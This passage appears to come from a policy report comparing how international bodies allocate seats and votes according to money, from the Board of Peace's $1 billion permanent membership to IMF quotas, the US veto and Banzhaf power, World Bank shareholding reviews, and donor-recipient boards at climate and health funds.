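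Of the ten largest UN donors in 2019–2021, only the United States joined the Board of Peace. France supported the Gaza plan but objected to the new organisation, and Slovenia's prime minister feared that the board's broad mandate would undermine the UN Charter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OSW, another Polish research institute, reports that Britain would not join a body to which Trump had also invited Vladimir Putin. Brazil and Mexico declined because the board had no Palestinian member.

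China, Russia, India and South Africa had not joined by late July either, according to NDTV. Trump withdrew Canada's invitation after a speech by its prime minister, Mark Carney. None of these explanations involves the price, and many of the governments that refused could have paid it.

The price put off some of the states that joined. O Dia reports that the presidents of Argentina and Paraguay became less enthusiastic when they learned of it, and that Indonesia's president ruled out paying. All three countries remained on the September list, as the charter allows.

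### Pledges and payments

At the first meeting, on 19 February 2026, Trump pledged $10 billion from the United States, although CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will contribute $10 billion to Board of Peace* noted that the source of the money was unclear. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each promised at least $1 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Board of Peace's official Gaza fund is empty*. Pledges totalled about $17 billion.

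Far less has arrived. In April, a source told Reuters that only the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and the United States had paid anything, and that they had paid less than $1 billion in total, according to The New Republic's *Trump's Plan to Create Peace in Gaza Is Already a Mess*. In late May, the reconstruction fund that the World Bank administers for the board was still empty. Donors had instead paid into a JPMorgan account, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

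The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace envoy to visit Russia and Japan* reported on 19 November that the board had received less than 2 per cent of the $17 billion, which is under $340 million from all donors combined. On these figures, no member, including the United States, had paid the $1 billion for permanent membership by then.

The United States may still do so. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee minority (2026) describes an administration effort to redirect $1.25 billion of humanitarian and peacekeeping aid to the board. If all of that money reached the board before the deadline, the United States would pass the threshold. According to The Times of Israel, the administration had sent only a tiny fraction of its $10 billion pledge by November. It may find it harder to obtain more money after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

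Nickolay Mladenov, the board's envoy for Gaza, said on 5 December that there was enough money but the board had not called in the pledges. It was waiting for Hamas to start disarming and for a Palestinian committee to take over public services, according to Jewish Insider's *Board of Peace official* (2026). This plausibly explains why the reconstruction fund is empty. But the delay could be a problem for any state that wants permanent membership, because the charter requires cash within the first year and does not count pledges. Trump could perhaps get round this, since he has the final say on what the charter means.

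The absence of buyers so far is weak evidence about demand, because a state that wants permanence has no reason to pay before the last few weeks, especially while the board's future is in doubt. Mladenov warned at the same event that the organisation might have to "pack up and leave" if the Gaza plan remained stalled.

### What $1 billion means for different members

The price is the same for every member, but their economies differ enormously in size. The table uses rounded 2024 figures for gross domestic product (GDP), a measure of national income.

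| Member | Income group | GDP | $1 billion as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | $540 billion | 0.2% |
| Indonesia | Upper-middle | $1,400 billion | 0.07% |
| Armenia | Upper-middle | $26 billion | 4% |
| Pakistan | Lower-middle | $370 billion | 0.3% |
| Cambodia | Lower-middle | $46 billion | 2% |

Relative to GDP, the price is about twelve times as high for Cambodia as for the Emirates. But this share depends on the size of an economy as well as on how poor its people are, so Indonesia would pay a smaller share than the richer Emirates, and Armenia a larger share than poorer Cambodia. These shares understate the burden on poorer countries, whose governments usually collect less of the national income in tax and have more urgent uses for the money.

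The Board of Peace charges every country the same price for permanent membership, regardless of national income, whereas the UN's scale of assessed contributions takes income into account. Flat membership dues, such as those of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, have the same drawback. A body could avoid it by setting the price as a share of national income. At 0.1 per cent of GDP, permanent membership would cost the United Arab Emirates $540 million and Cambodia $46 million.

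### A fixed price compared with a ranking

Under a ranking like those at the Peacebuilding Commission and UN Women, a state's chances of a seat depend on what others give. Suppose a body gives seats to its top three donors, and four states contribute $900 million, $700 million, $500 million and $400 million. If the fourth state raises its contribution to $600 million, it takes the third state's seat. To get the seat back, the third state must pay more than $600 million, and it may then be outbid again.

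With a threshold of $500 million and no limit on seats, the fourth state would have joined the other three without displacing any of them. Each government would also have known the cost of a seat in advance.

Offering permanent membership at a fixed price leaves the number of permanent members uncertain, whereas giving seats to the largest contributors fixes the number of seats. Income is equally hard to predict under both rules. If all 28 members of the Board of Peace had paid, it would have raised more than $28 billion and its chairman would have had no terms left to renew, but if none pays, it will have no permanent members and no income from the offer.

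The two rules also encourage different kinds of giving. Under a threshold, a state gains nothing by giving more than the required amount or by falling just short of it. Giving the Board of Peace $900 million brings a state no closer to permanent membership than giving nothing. The board also asks for the money only once, whereas a state must keep giving to hold a ranked seat.

When a seat has a fixed price, richer states cannot outbid developing countries for it. This helps only countries that can afford it, and few developing countries could justify spending $1 billion on a seat. Developing countries may do better under a ranking that compares them with each other, as UN Women's does for contributors outside the donor committee.

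The board's one-year deadline is a further disadvantage. A country that grows richer can rise later in a ranking of contributors, but under the Board of Peace's current charter it could not buy permanent membership after January 2027.

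## Votes in proportion to capital at the IMF and World Bank

At the IMF and the World Bank, a member's votes depend mostly on how much money it contributes, but it can contribute more to gain votes only if the other members agree. States with large shares can therefore stop a rising state from overtaking them by contributing more. In the Peacebuilding Commission, by contrast, a donor that gives more rises in the ranking without needing the others' approval.

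### The quota formula

Each IMF member has a quota that sets what the member must pay in, fixes most of its votes, guides how much it can borrow, and determines its share when the fund issues special drawing rights (SDRs), according to a statement from the fund's April meetings (IMF, 2026). SDRs are a reserve asset and the fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.30 in December 2024.

The IMF starts from a formula with four variables. Each is the member's share of the world total.

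| Variable | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | Size of the economy, at a blend of market exchange rates (60%) and domestic purchasing power (40%) |
| Openness | 30% | Payments to and receipts from other countries |
| Variability | 15% | How much foreign receipts and capital flows swing over time |
| Reserves | 5% | The government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets |

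The fund adds the weighted shares together and raises the result to the power of 0.95:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

It then scales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The exponent helps small economies a little. Before the scaling, it raises a share of 15 per cent by about a tenth and a share of 0.015 per cent by more than half.

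GDP and reserves represent a member's ability to pay, and variability represents its likely need to borrow. But the formula measures variability as an amount of money, so a large economy with mild swings can score higher than a small one with frequent crises. Openness favours countries that trade heavily with their neighbours, including members of the euro area, which need no foreign currency to trade with each other. In 2016 the IMF calculated the effects of dropping variability or excluding trade within currency unions, but the 2008 formula is still in use.

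### The quota that members negotiate

The formula only guides the negotiations. A new member gets a quota in the same range as similar existing members. After that, quotas change mainly through general reviews, which the fund must hold at least every five years. In a typical review, members divide most of any increase in proportion to existing quotas, so each member's share changes little even when the total grows. Each member must also consent to its own increase and pay for it, normally a quarter in SDRs or widely used currencies and the rest in its own currency.

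A country's quota can differ greatly from its formula share. China has 6.4 per cent of quotas, less than half its formula share, while the United States has 17.4 per cent, more than its formula share. Japan's quota is still slightly larger than China's, though China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's at market exchange rates.

### From quota to votes

Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes, which are the same for every member. The figures in the table are calculated from the votes at 30 April 2025, which the IMF (2025) published in the appendices to its annual report.

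| Member | Quota (SDR million) | Votes for quota | Basic votes | Total | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82,994.2 | 829,942 | 1,452 | 831,394 | 16.49% |
| China | 30,482.9 | 304,829 | 1,452 | 306,281 | 6.08% |
| India | 13,114.4 | 131,144 | 1,452 | 132,596 | 2.63% |
| The Gambia | 62.2 | 622 | 1,452 | 2,074 | 0.04% |

Basic votes make up 70 per cent of The Gambia's votes and less than 0.2 per cent of the United States'. They triple The Gambia's share of all votes, from 0.013 to 0.041 per cent, and reduce the United States' share by almost a percentage point.

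The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 per cent of all votes in the 1940s. The number per member stayed the same while quotas grew, and by the early 2000s basic votes had shrunk to about 2 per cent of the total. *The Governance* (2024), a paper on the website of the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on the IMF and World Bank, blames this decline for part of the imbalance between industrial and developing countries. That criticism describes the position before a reform agreed in 2008, which tripled basic votes. According to an IMF paper on the amendment, the reform also made them a constant share of all votes, now 5.5 per cent, so they rise automatically whenever quotas do.

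Doubling today's basic votes would reduce the US share to 15.7 per cent. Nearly tripling them would reduce it to below 15 per cent, and the United States would lose its veto.

### From votes to directors

The IMF's 191 members elect 25 directors to its executive board. In April 2025 seven members each had their own director: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia. The other members shared the remaining 18, except for Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which did not take part in the 2024 election and so had no director to cast their votes.

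Countries form constituencies by agreement, and the division of votes within them varies a great deal. The Gambia belongs to a group of 14 West African states with 70,699 votes, of which Nigeria has 37 per cent and The Gambia 3 per cent. India has 86 per cent of the votes in a constituency with Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. Canada has two-thirds of the votes in its group, which also includes Ireland and ten Caribbean states.

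Because a director casts the constituency's votes as a block, Bangladesh's 12,118 votes go the same way as India's even when the two disagree, unless India has its director abstain. The Gambia is somewhat better off, because no single member dominates its group and the director needs support from several governments to be elected. But The Gambia's votes would rarely decide that election.

Until 2016 the five IMF members with the largest quotas (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) appointed their directors. An amendment to the fund's articles, its founding treaty, then required all directors to be elected. Each of the five can still elect a director with its own votes alone, so in practice they lost very little. The amendment also allowed them to join constituencies, so two European countries could now combine their seats to make room for others. As of April 2025, none of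 the five had joined one. The World Bank keeps the older rule, under which its five largest shareholders each appoint a director and the other members elect the rest.

### The 85 per cent majority

The majority required at the IMF depends on the decision. *The International Monetary Fund*, a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, distinguishes ordinary decisions from those that need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes.

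| IMF decision | Majority needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and most policies | Simple majority of votes cast | No |
| Some financial matters, such as the basic interest rate on loans | 70% of all votes | No |
| Quotas, new SDRs, gold sales, the number of directors | 85% of all votes | Yes |
| Amendments to the articles | 85% of all votes and three-fifths of members | Yes |

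The last row is a double majority because it counts members as well as votes. *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), an explainer by the Bretton Woods Project, a London group critical of both bodies, states that votes on "substantive issues" need 85 per cent. That is too broad, because a loan to Pakistan is a substantive issue but does not need 85 per cent, so the United States cannot block it without allies.

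IMF members hold 5,041,052 votes in all, so just over 756,000 are enough to defeat a proposal that needs 85 per cent. The United States has about 75,000 more than that, and no other member has half the number required. The US share was around 30 per cent when the IMF began work. As that share fell, members raised the highest voting threshold from 80 to 85 per cent, which preserved the US veto.

Groups of members can also block these decisions. Japan, China and Germany could do it together, with 17.5 per cent of the votes. So could the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but only since it expanded. Its first five members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) have 14.1 per cent, but with Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates the group has 16.8 per cent, slightly more than the United States. The ten could use these votes when the fund's assembly, the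 Board of Governors, votes on quotas, because each government casts its own votes there, whereas on the executive board several of them share directors with countries outside the group. They would also have to agree with one another, which is much harder for a group that includes both India and China than for the United States acting alone.

The World Bank requires an 85 per cent majority only to amend its articles. A capital increase needs 75 per cent of the vote, so the United States, with around 16 per cent, cannot block one alone. But each shareholder has the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. China can therefore raise its share only if other members agree to buy less than they are entitled to.

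### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Suppose a board has four members, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 51. The members with 30 and 20 votes have the same influence, even though one has 50% more votes than the other.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, shows why. It lists every combination of members that could pass a decision and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the combination would fail without it. The members here are A, B, C and D, in order of size.

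| Winning combination | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, which makes twelve in all. Their shares of power are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B would gain no power by paying for its ten extra votes, because C, in B's place, would succeed in every combination where B does.

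The threshold matters as much as the votes. If the same board needs 85 votes, only two combinations pass: A, B and C together, or all four members. A, B and C are critical in both, so each has a third of the power, and D has none. D still has a seat and 10 per cent of the votes, but those votes can never change the outcome. The higher threshold also makes decisions much harder to pass. Of the 16 possible combinations of members (counting the empty one), seven can pass a decision at 51 votes and only two at 85.

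The same count, made approximately for the IMF's 25 directors, gives the United States about 21 per cent of the power on decisions that need a simple majority, compared with 16.7 per cent of the votes that the directors can cast. Every other director has a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. A country with one large block of votes gains because the rest are split into many small blocks, which seldom all oppose it. If the four governments in India's constituency settled their differences by weighted majority, India would win every time and the other three would have no power.

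The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but Germany sides with France far more often than with Iran. It also leaves out arguments, favours and the work staff do before a proposal reaches the board. It measures only the power that the voting rules give each member, and it is most useful for detecting seats like D's, which appear to give influence but don't.

### How the IMF's voting shares have changed

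The 2008 reform had five parts (IMF, 2008). The first, in 2006, raised the quotas of the four members that the fund considered most underrepresented (China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey). The other four were the current quota formula, a second round of increases based on it, more basic votes, and extra resources for the two African directors, whose constituencies had the heaviest workload.

Members agreed a larger reform in 2010. It doubled total quotas from SDR 238.5 billion to 477 billion, according to the IMF, and protected the shares of the poorest members. It also moved more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and underrepresented economies. China's share rose from about 4 to 6.4 per cent. The US government supported the reform, but the other members had to wait five years for Congress to approve it, in December 2015. It took effect in January 2016.

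Voting shares have barely moved since. The fifteenth review ended in 2020 without any increase, and the sixteenth ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every quota by half. Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* points out that equal percentage increases leave voting shares roughly unchanged. The Gambia's votes, for example, would rise to about 3,100, but its share would still be 0.04 per cent.

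Even this increase stalled. It needs the consent of members holding 85 per cent of quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025), so it cannot take effect without the United States. Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported it. Lawder and Shalal report for Reuters that some Republicans think the agreement favours China because it includes a promise to revise shares later. Donald Trump's budget request for the following year included the increase again. In May 2026 the executive board extended the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

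The US government has a veto over new SDRs at the IMF because they need 85 per cent of the votes. Congress in effect has a veto too, since it can limit how the US government votes. Some members want to strengthen that power. An amendment by Hill (2026), in *International Monetary Fund Reform*, would halve the amount of new SDRs that the US government can support without asking Congress. French Hill, a Republican, chairs the House committee that oversees US policy on the IMF.

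The seventeenth review is due in 2028. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, call it the first real chance since 2010 to shift votes significantly between countries. They predict that members will see the outcome as illegitimate if neither the formula nor the shares change, and name US and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as a main obstacle. In April 2026 members agreed on the Diriyah principles for the review, named after the Saudi town where officials had discussed them. The principles call for quota shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but also for protecting the poorest and avoiding "excessive change in any single review". Countries that want a large shift in shares and countries that oppose one can both accept this text because it settles very little. The G-24's *2026 Spring Meetings Final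 Communique* (2026) welcomed the principles as an important milestone.

### A third director for sub-Saharan Africa

Adding seats has been much easier than redistributing votes. The World Bank added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, and the IMF did the same in 2024. The IMF's governors approved the new seat, the board's 25th, in July with more than the required 85 per cent, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands Executive Board to 25*, and the October election filled it.

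Before the change, two directors represented 23 countries each. Three directors now represent 45 countries, in groups of 14, 14 and 17, while Somalia has moved to a mostly Arab constituency. The region gained a third director and smaller constituencies, but no votes. Together, the three directors cast 4.6 per cent of the total vote, less than Germany's 5.3 per cent. Two of them have 1.4 per cent each, the smallest shares on the board.

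Large shareholders agreed to the new seat in October 2023, at meetings where they left voting shares unchanged, TRENDS MENA reported. No existing director had to leave to make room, which helps explain why they accepted it. François Villeroy de Galhau, then governor of the French central bank, said at the meetings that quotas would inevitably be revised at some point, but that China and others who gained from the revision would have to accept "common rules of the game".

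### The World Bank's shareholding review

World Bank members get one vote per share, plus basic votes that make up about 5.5 per cent of the total, much as at the IMF. The bank's reforms in 2008 and 2010 doubled the share of basic votes and raised the combined voting power of developing and transition countries to 47 per cent. The bank includes some fairly rich countries in that group. A capital increase in 2018 raised China's voting power from 4.5 to 5.7 per cent.

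The bank also has a formula to guide its reviews, but this one includes donations. GDP has a weight of 80 per cent, and contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the bank's fund for the poorest countries, have the other 20 per cent. A member can therefore strengthen its claim to more votes in the bank by giving money to IDA, but this does not guarantee it the votes. The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*, a Reuters report from October 2026 on a study by the Center for Global Development, puts China's share at around 6 per cent, less than half of what the formula would give it. By then China had pledged $1.5 billion in IDA's last fundraising round and was its fifth-largest donor.

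The latest review began in 2025. *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary* (Chapman, 2025) is the boldest case for change from a large shareholder. In it, Jenny Chapman, Britain's development minister, said that 24 low-income countries held 1.4 per cent of the shares, while the six largest shareholders held 40 per cent. She asked for proposals to give more votes to the countries that rely most on the bank, but did not offer to give up any of Britain's votes.

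The World Bank's latest shareholding review produced no change. In April 2026 a document for the ministers who oversee the bank reported that there was "not sufficient support for issuing new shares", according to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). The 2020 review ended the same way, and the next is due in 2030. Vestergaarde and Wade, who interviewed directors and staff about the reviews since 2008, blame politics for the repeated failures. The United States resists a meaningful increase for China, and European countries do not want to give up their own seats.

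The stalemate over China has also hurt low-income countries, whose share could be doubled by transferring just 1.4 percentage points. If the six largest shareholders gave up all of that, they would still have 38.6 per cent between them. But any review of shares has to deal with China, so small changes tend to fail along with large ones.

### The creditors' case

Martinez-Diaz noted that creditors will not put up capital without control over it. A government has to persuade its legislature to pay, and the legislature will ask who decides where the money goes. The United States has a veto and the largest block of votes at the IMF, yet the IMF has struggled to get Congress to approve an increase in contributions that would leave the US share unchanged. A fund in which borrowers had the majority would presumably find it even harder to win approval. It might then have less to lend, which would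 hurt the borrowers most.

The usual reply is that the risk is small. A quota payment is closer to a deposit than a gift, since the member gets a claim on the fund in return, and borrowers nearly always repay the IMF before other lenders. In the year to April 2025 they repaid SDR 19.7 billion. The World Bank has never had to call on its shareholders' promised capital. Creditors can answer that their control produced this record. Neither body has ever run without that control, so no evidence from either can settle the point.

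A better objection accepts the creditors' premise that capital at risk justifies votes. On that premise, a state willing to put in more should get more votes. China is willing, but the existing creditors refuse to let it. Western officials told Reuters that there is no consensus on a new distribution of shares and that China lacks transparency. China increasingly resembles the other large creditors, since it cut its yearly borrowing from development banks from $8 billion in 2021 to $4.7 billion in 2024, and the World Bank will stop lending to it after 2031. There may be good reasons to limit China's influence, but they are political and cannot rest on the principle that those who pay should decide.

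### The borrowers' case

IMF loans come with conditions on taxes, public spending, exchange rates and much else. The people who live under those conditions have almost no say in setting them. Forty-eight countries drew money from the IMF in the year to April 2025, from Argentina and Ukraine to São Tomé and Príncipe. Their votes, added up from the fund's tables, come to 5.9 per cent of the total, which is less than Japan's share alone. Thirteen rich countries, none of which borrowed that year, hold 50.5 per cent. The Gambia drew SDR 17 million, more than a quarter of its quota, and had one in every 2,400 votes on its own programme.

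Countries are legally free not to borrow, but this is a weak defence of votes in proportion to capital, because a government that has run out of foreign currency seldom has another lender, and those that might lend often wait for the IMF to approve a programme first. A stronger defence is that borrowers have a conflict of interest. A board they controlled would be setting the terms of its own members' loans, and it might be too lenient to get the money back for the next country in trouble.

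This is a good argument against a borrowers' majority, but the borrowers are very far from having one. If members doubled everyone's basic votes, the 48 countries would have 6.9 per cent of the vote. Tripling them would give these countries 7.8 per cent and end the US veto over changes to the rules. Raising basic votes therefore cannot give borrowers much weight in decisions on loans. The United States would also have to agree to any increase, because it requires an amendment, which needs 85 per cent of the votes.

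A larger share for the big emerging economies would not necessarily help the states that borrow, either. Raising China and India to their formula shares would make the IMF more representative of the world economy, but neither country currently borrows from it, and The Gambia would still have 0.04 per cent of the votes. As China and India lend more, their interests may also become more like those of the older creditors.

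## Boards divided between donors and recipients

Countries that borrow from the IMF have few of its votes, but recipient countries have at least half the board seats at the Global Environment Facility and the Green Climate Fund. These two funds and four others with related designs reserve some seats for donors and others for recipients. A donor that pays more may get its own seat instead of sharing one, but it cannot take a seat from the recipients.

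### The Global Environment Facility after 1994

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives grants for environmental projects in poorer countries, on problems such as deforestation and mercury pollution. It started in 1991 as a three-year pilot inside the World Bank, with about $1 billion. According to *Principles or Principals* (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney, 2011), only states that gave or arranged money counted as participants. The first 21 donors each contributed at least SDR 4 million.

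In negotiations over the Global Environment Facility (GEF), developing countries wanted one vote for each state, as in the UN General Assembly, while donors preferred something closer to the World Bank's weighted voting. According to *Caught in legal limbo*, a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, one of several compromises that negotiators considered would have left donors with a veto over how the fund allocated its money. In March 1994, 73 states accepted a founding document that made the GEF a separate institution and allowed each side to block the other.

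The GEF's governing board, the Council, has 32 members. GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) reproduces the rule: 16 seats for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Those last two seats also represent recipients, so recipients hold 18 seats in total. For most grants, a recipient is any country that can borrow from the World Bank or qualifies for core aid from the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

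Each seat represents a constituency, and GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011) sets different rules for how recipients and donors form them. Recipients form theirs within regions, with six seats for Africa, six for Asia and the Pacific, and four for Latin America and the Caribbean. They are supposed to consider fair representation, shared environmental problems, and what each country has paid. Donors group themselves mainly by total contributions, so the largest donors usually have their own seat and smaller ones share.

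The size of a country's contribution does not explain every seat. When Marcoux and colleagues wrote, China and Iran each had a seat to themselves, although some countries in shared constituencies had given more.

### How the double majority works

The Council tries to decide by consensus. If it cannot, any member may call for a vote. The proposal then passes only if the states in favour both make up 60 per cent of all participants and have made 60 per cent of all contributions. Opponents with just over 40 per cent on either measure can therefore block it.

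The GEF had 186 member states in June 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026). A proposal needs the support of 112 of them, so 75 states can block it even if none of them has ever paid anything. Far more than 75 of the members are developing countries.

Donors can block a proposal through the second test, and it might take only a few of them. The GEF's founding document lists 27 states that pledged a total of SDR 1,394 million to its first fundraising round, which covered 1994 to 1997. The United States pledged 307 million and Japan 296 million, together about 43 percent of the total. Those two states might therefore have been able to block a proposal that the other 71 founding states supported.

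| | States | Share of states | Pledges | Share of pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 71 | 97% | SDR 791 million | 57% |
| Against | 2 | 3% | SDR 603 million | 43% |
| Needed to pass | 44 | 60% | SDR 837 million | 60% |

The proposal fails. It would also fail if every donor supported it and 30 states that had pledged nothing opposed it, because only 43 of the 73 would then be in favour.

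An actual vote in 1994 would have given slightly different figures, because the rule also counts contributions to the pilot. Donors' shares have also become more equal since then. The three largest donors in the 2022–2026 round together pledged roughly 30 per cent of the money, so two donors alone probably could not block a decision today.

Because the GEF counts everything a state has paid since 1991, donors keep most of their voting power when they stop paying. Donors had pledged $24.9 billion by September 2025, nearly all of it in binding commitments, according to the fund's financial report (GEF, 2025). If a state had provided 15 per cent of that sum and then gave nothing to a further round of $3.9 billion, its share would fall only to 13 per cent. At the Peacebuilding Commission, a state that stopped paying would drop off the donor list within a few years.

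The GEF also treats small members of a constituency better than the IMF does, because a GEF Council member may cast each state's vote separately, while an IMF Executive Director must cast them as a block.

Neither side can easily change these rules. Amendments need consensus in the Assembly, which includes all 186 member states, and then approval from the GEF's founders, the World Bank and two UN agencies.

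### Equal blocks at the Green Climate Fund

Unlike the GEF, the Green Climate Fund (GCF) gives contributions no weight in its votes. According to the Green Climate Fund, its board has 24 members, half from developed and half from developing countries, and governments approved its founding instrument in Durban in December 2011. It became fully operational in 2015 (Climate Funds Update, 2026). In 2025 it approved 50 proposals worth $3.25 billion, a record year according to GCF Watch's *10 Years into funding, Green Climate Fund Seeks to Update its Strategic* (2026).

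The Durban decision, which Gender Climate Tracker's *Launching the Green Climate Fund* reproduces, gives Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean three seats each out of the 12 for developing countries on the fund's board. Small island states and the least developed countries have one seat each, and the last goes to developing countries outside those groups. Developed countries divide their own 12 seats, and the biggest contributors have generally had one each.

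The founding instrument required the board to agree on a way of taking decisions when consensus failed. The board took more than seven years to do so, and until then any member could hold up a decision. In July 2018 the board ended a meeting without approving any projects.

The argument over a voting rule also divided developing countries. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports that members from vulnerable countries sided with rich countries in asking for a change that would release money faster. Ronald Jumeau of Seychelles said that slow decisions hurt the countries the fund was meant to help. Large emerging economies resisted because they suspected donors of trying to attach conditions to the money.

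The board finally adopted a voting rule in July 2019. A proposal needs the support of four-fifths of the members voting (20 votes if all 24 vote), and it fails if four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members oppose it. Four members from either group can therefore block a proposal that the whole other group supports, whatever their governments have paid. But the small islands and the least developed countries have only two reserved seats between them. Unless they also hold regional seats, they need help from larger developing countries to block anything.

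The fixed blocks also cause difficulty as countries grow richer. The GCF follows the 1992 UN climate convention, under which South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia still count as developing. Developed countries want more of these countries to contribute. Third World Network reports that, in a dispute over the GCF's next fundraising round, developing-country board members objected to a policy paper on widening the group of contributors. They argued that the convention makes developed countries responsible for providing the money.

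The seating rule gives richer developing countries little reason to contribute. A country on the recipient side gets no extra votes for contributing, and it may fear losing the right to be treated as a developing country if it pays like a donor. At the IMF, by contrast, China has wanted to pay more because it would get more votes.

### Sharing out donor seats at the Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, has a board with ten voting members in a donor block and ten in a recipient block. The donor block has eight seats for governments, one for private foundations and one for business. The recipient block has seven for developing countries and three for non-governmental members, including one for people living with or affected by the diseases. If the board cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each block, so four members of either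 block can stop it.

Donor governments divide their eight seats among themselves, largely by size of pledge. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan have each led a seat in recent years. The European Commission has shared one with several EU countries, including Italy and Spain, and Canada has shared one with Switzerland and Australia. The eighth belongs to Point Seven, a group named after the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. Its members include the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Governments outside these groups that pledge at least $10 million can join another constituency, which attends board meetings but has no vote.

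This arrangement gives smaller donors a way onto the board that a ranking like the Peacebuilding Commission's would not. None of the Point Seven countries has to contribute more than Germany to be represented, but they must agree on a common position, and each has only a fraction of a vote.

The largest donor gets much less formal power than it would at a development bank. In November 2025, the United States pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund, about 41 per cent of the $11.3 billion that donors announced for the next three years. It holds one of the 20 votes on the fund's board.

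### The Pandemic Fund's second draft

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. Donors led the early design in 2022. Developing countries and civil society groups objected that the people the fund was supposed to help had too little say in running it, and they won a larger role. When the board began work that September, it had nine seats for donor governments, nine for recipient governments, two for civil society groups and one for foundations.

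The Pandemic Fund calls recipient governments "co-investors" because they also spend their own money on preparing for pandemics. This is a broader definition of contribution than the GEF's, which counts only money that goes through the GEF. Under the broader definition, poor countries get credit for paying most of the running costs of their own health systems. But a board would probably struggle to rank countries by such spending, because governments would have a strong incentive to relabel existing spending as pandemic preparation. The Pandemic Fund avoids this problem by giving co-investors equal votes.

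### Two funds where developing countries have the majority

The Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with the effects of climate change, grew out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its board has 16 members. Each of the five UN regional groups has two seats, and small island states and the least developed countries have one each. Developed countries and developing countries each have two more. At least ten of the 16 members therefore come from countries that the climate convention defines as developing.

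Each member has one vote, and a decision needs a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. With everyone present, that means 11 votes, so ten developing-country members need one more vote to pass a decision. Developed countries are weaker here than at the other climate funds because they have four guaranteed seats and need six votes to block a decision.

Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which deals with harm from climate change that countries could not avoid. Developing countries have 14 of the 26 seats on its board, and developed countries have 12. A proposal put to a vote needs a four-fifths majority, which is 21 members when all of them vote, so any six can defeat it. Developed countries can therefore block a proposal with half their seats. If the board decided by simple majority, the 14 members from developing countries could pass a proposal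 without any support from developed countries.

| Fund | Donor seats | Recipient seats | What counts as a contribution | If consensus fails | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Environment Facility | 14 | 18 | All payments since 1991, which also carry votes | 60% of states and 60% of contributions | $3.9 billion pledged for 2026–2030 |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 | 12 | Grants, loans and capital, with no effect on votes | Four-fifths, unless four members from one side object | About $10 billion for 2024–2027, without the cancelled US pledge |
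| Global Fund | 10 | 10 | Pledges, which affect only the division of donor seats | Two-thirds of each side | $11.3 billion announced for 2026–2028 |
| Pandemic Fund | 10, including one for foundations | 9, plus 2 for civil society | Payments to the fund; recipients count as co-investors | Members seek consensus first | About $3 billion pledged since 2022 |
| Adaptation Fund | At least 4 | At least 10 | Voluntary payments and a levy on carbon credits, with no effect on votes | Two-thirds | Over $1.2 billion committed to projects since 2010 |
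| Loss and damage fund | 12 | 14 | Voluntary payments, with no effect on votes | Four-fifths | Just under $0.8 billion pledged since 2023 |

### Did equal seats bring equal influence?

The GEF offers the best test because its voting rules changed in 1994 while its purpose stayed the same. Marcoux and colleagues checked whether developing countries got more of what they wanted after the change. They expected more money for local problems such as dirty water and eroded soil, which recipients tended to care about more than global ones. They also expected more countries to receive grants, and the World Bank, the donors' preferred manager of projects, to lose work to UN agencies.

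Marcoux and colleagues found no dramatic change of any of these kinds. The GEF brought in more agencies to run projects, but only some years later, and the World Bank kept a large role. They called their paper an early draft and said the result puzzled them, so the finding is suggestive at best.

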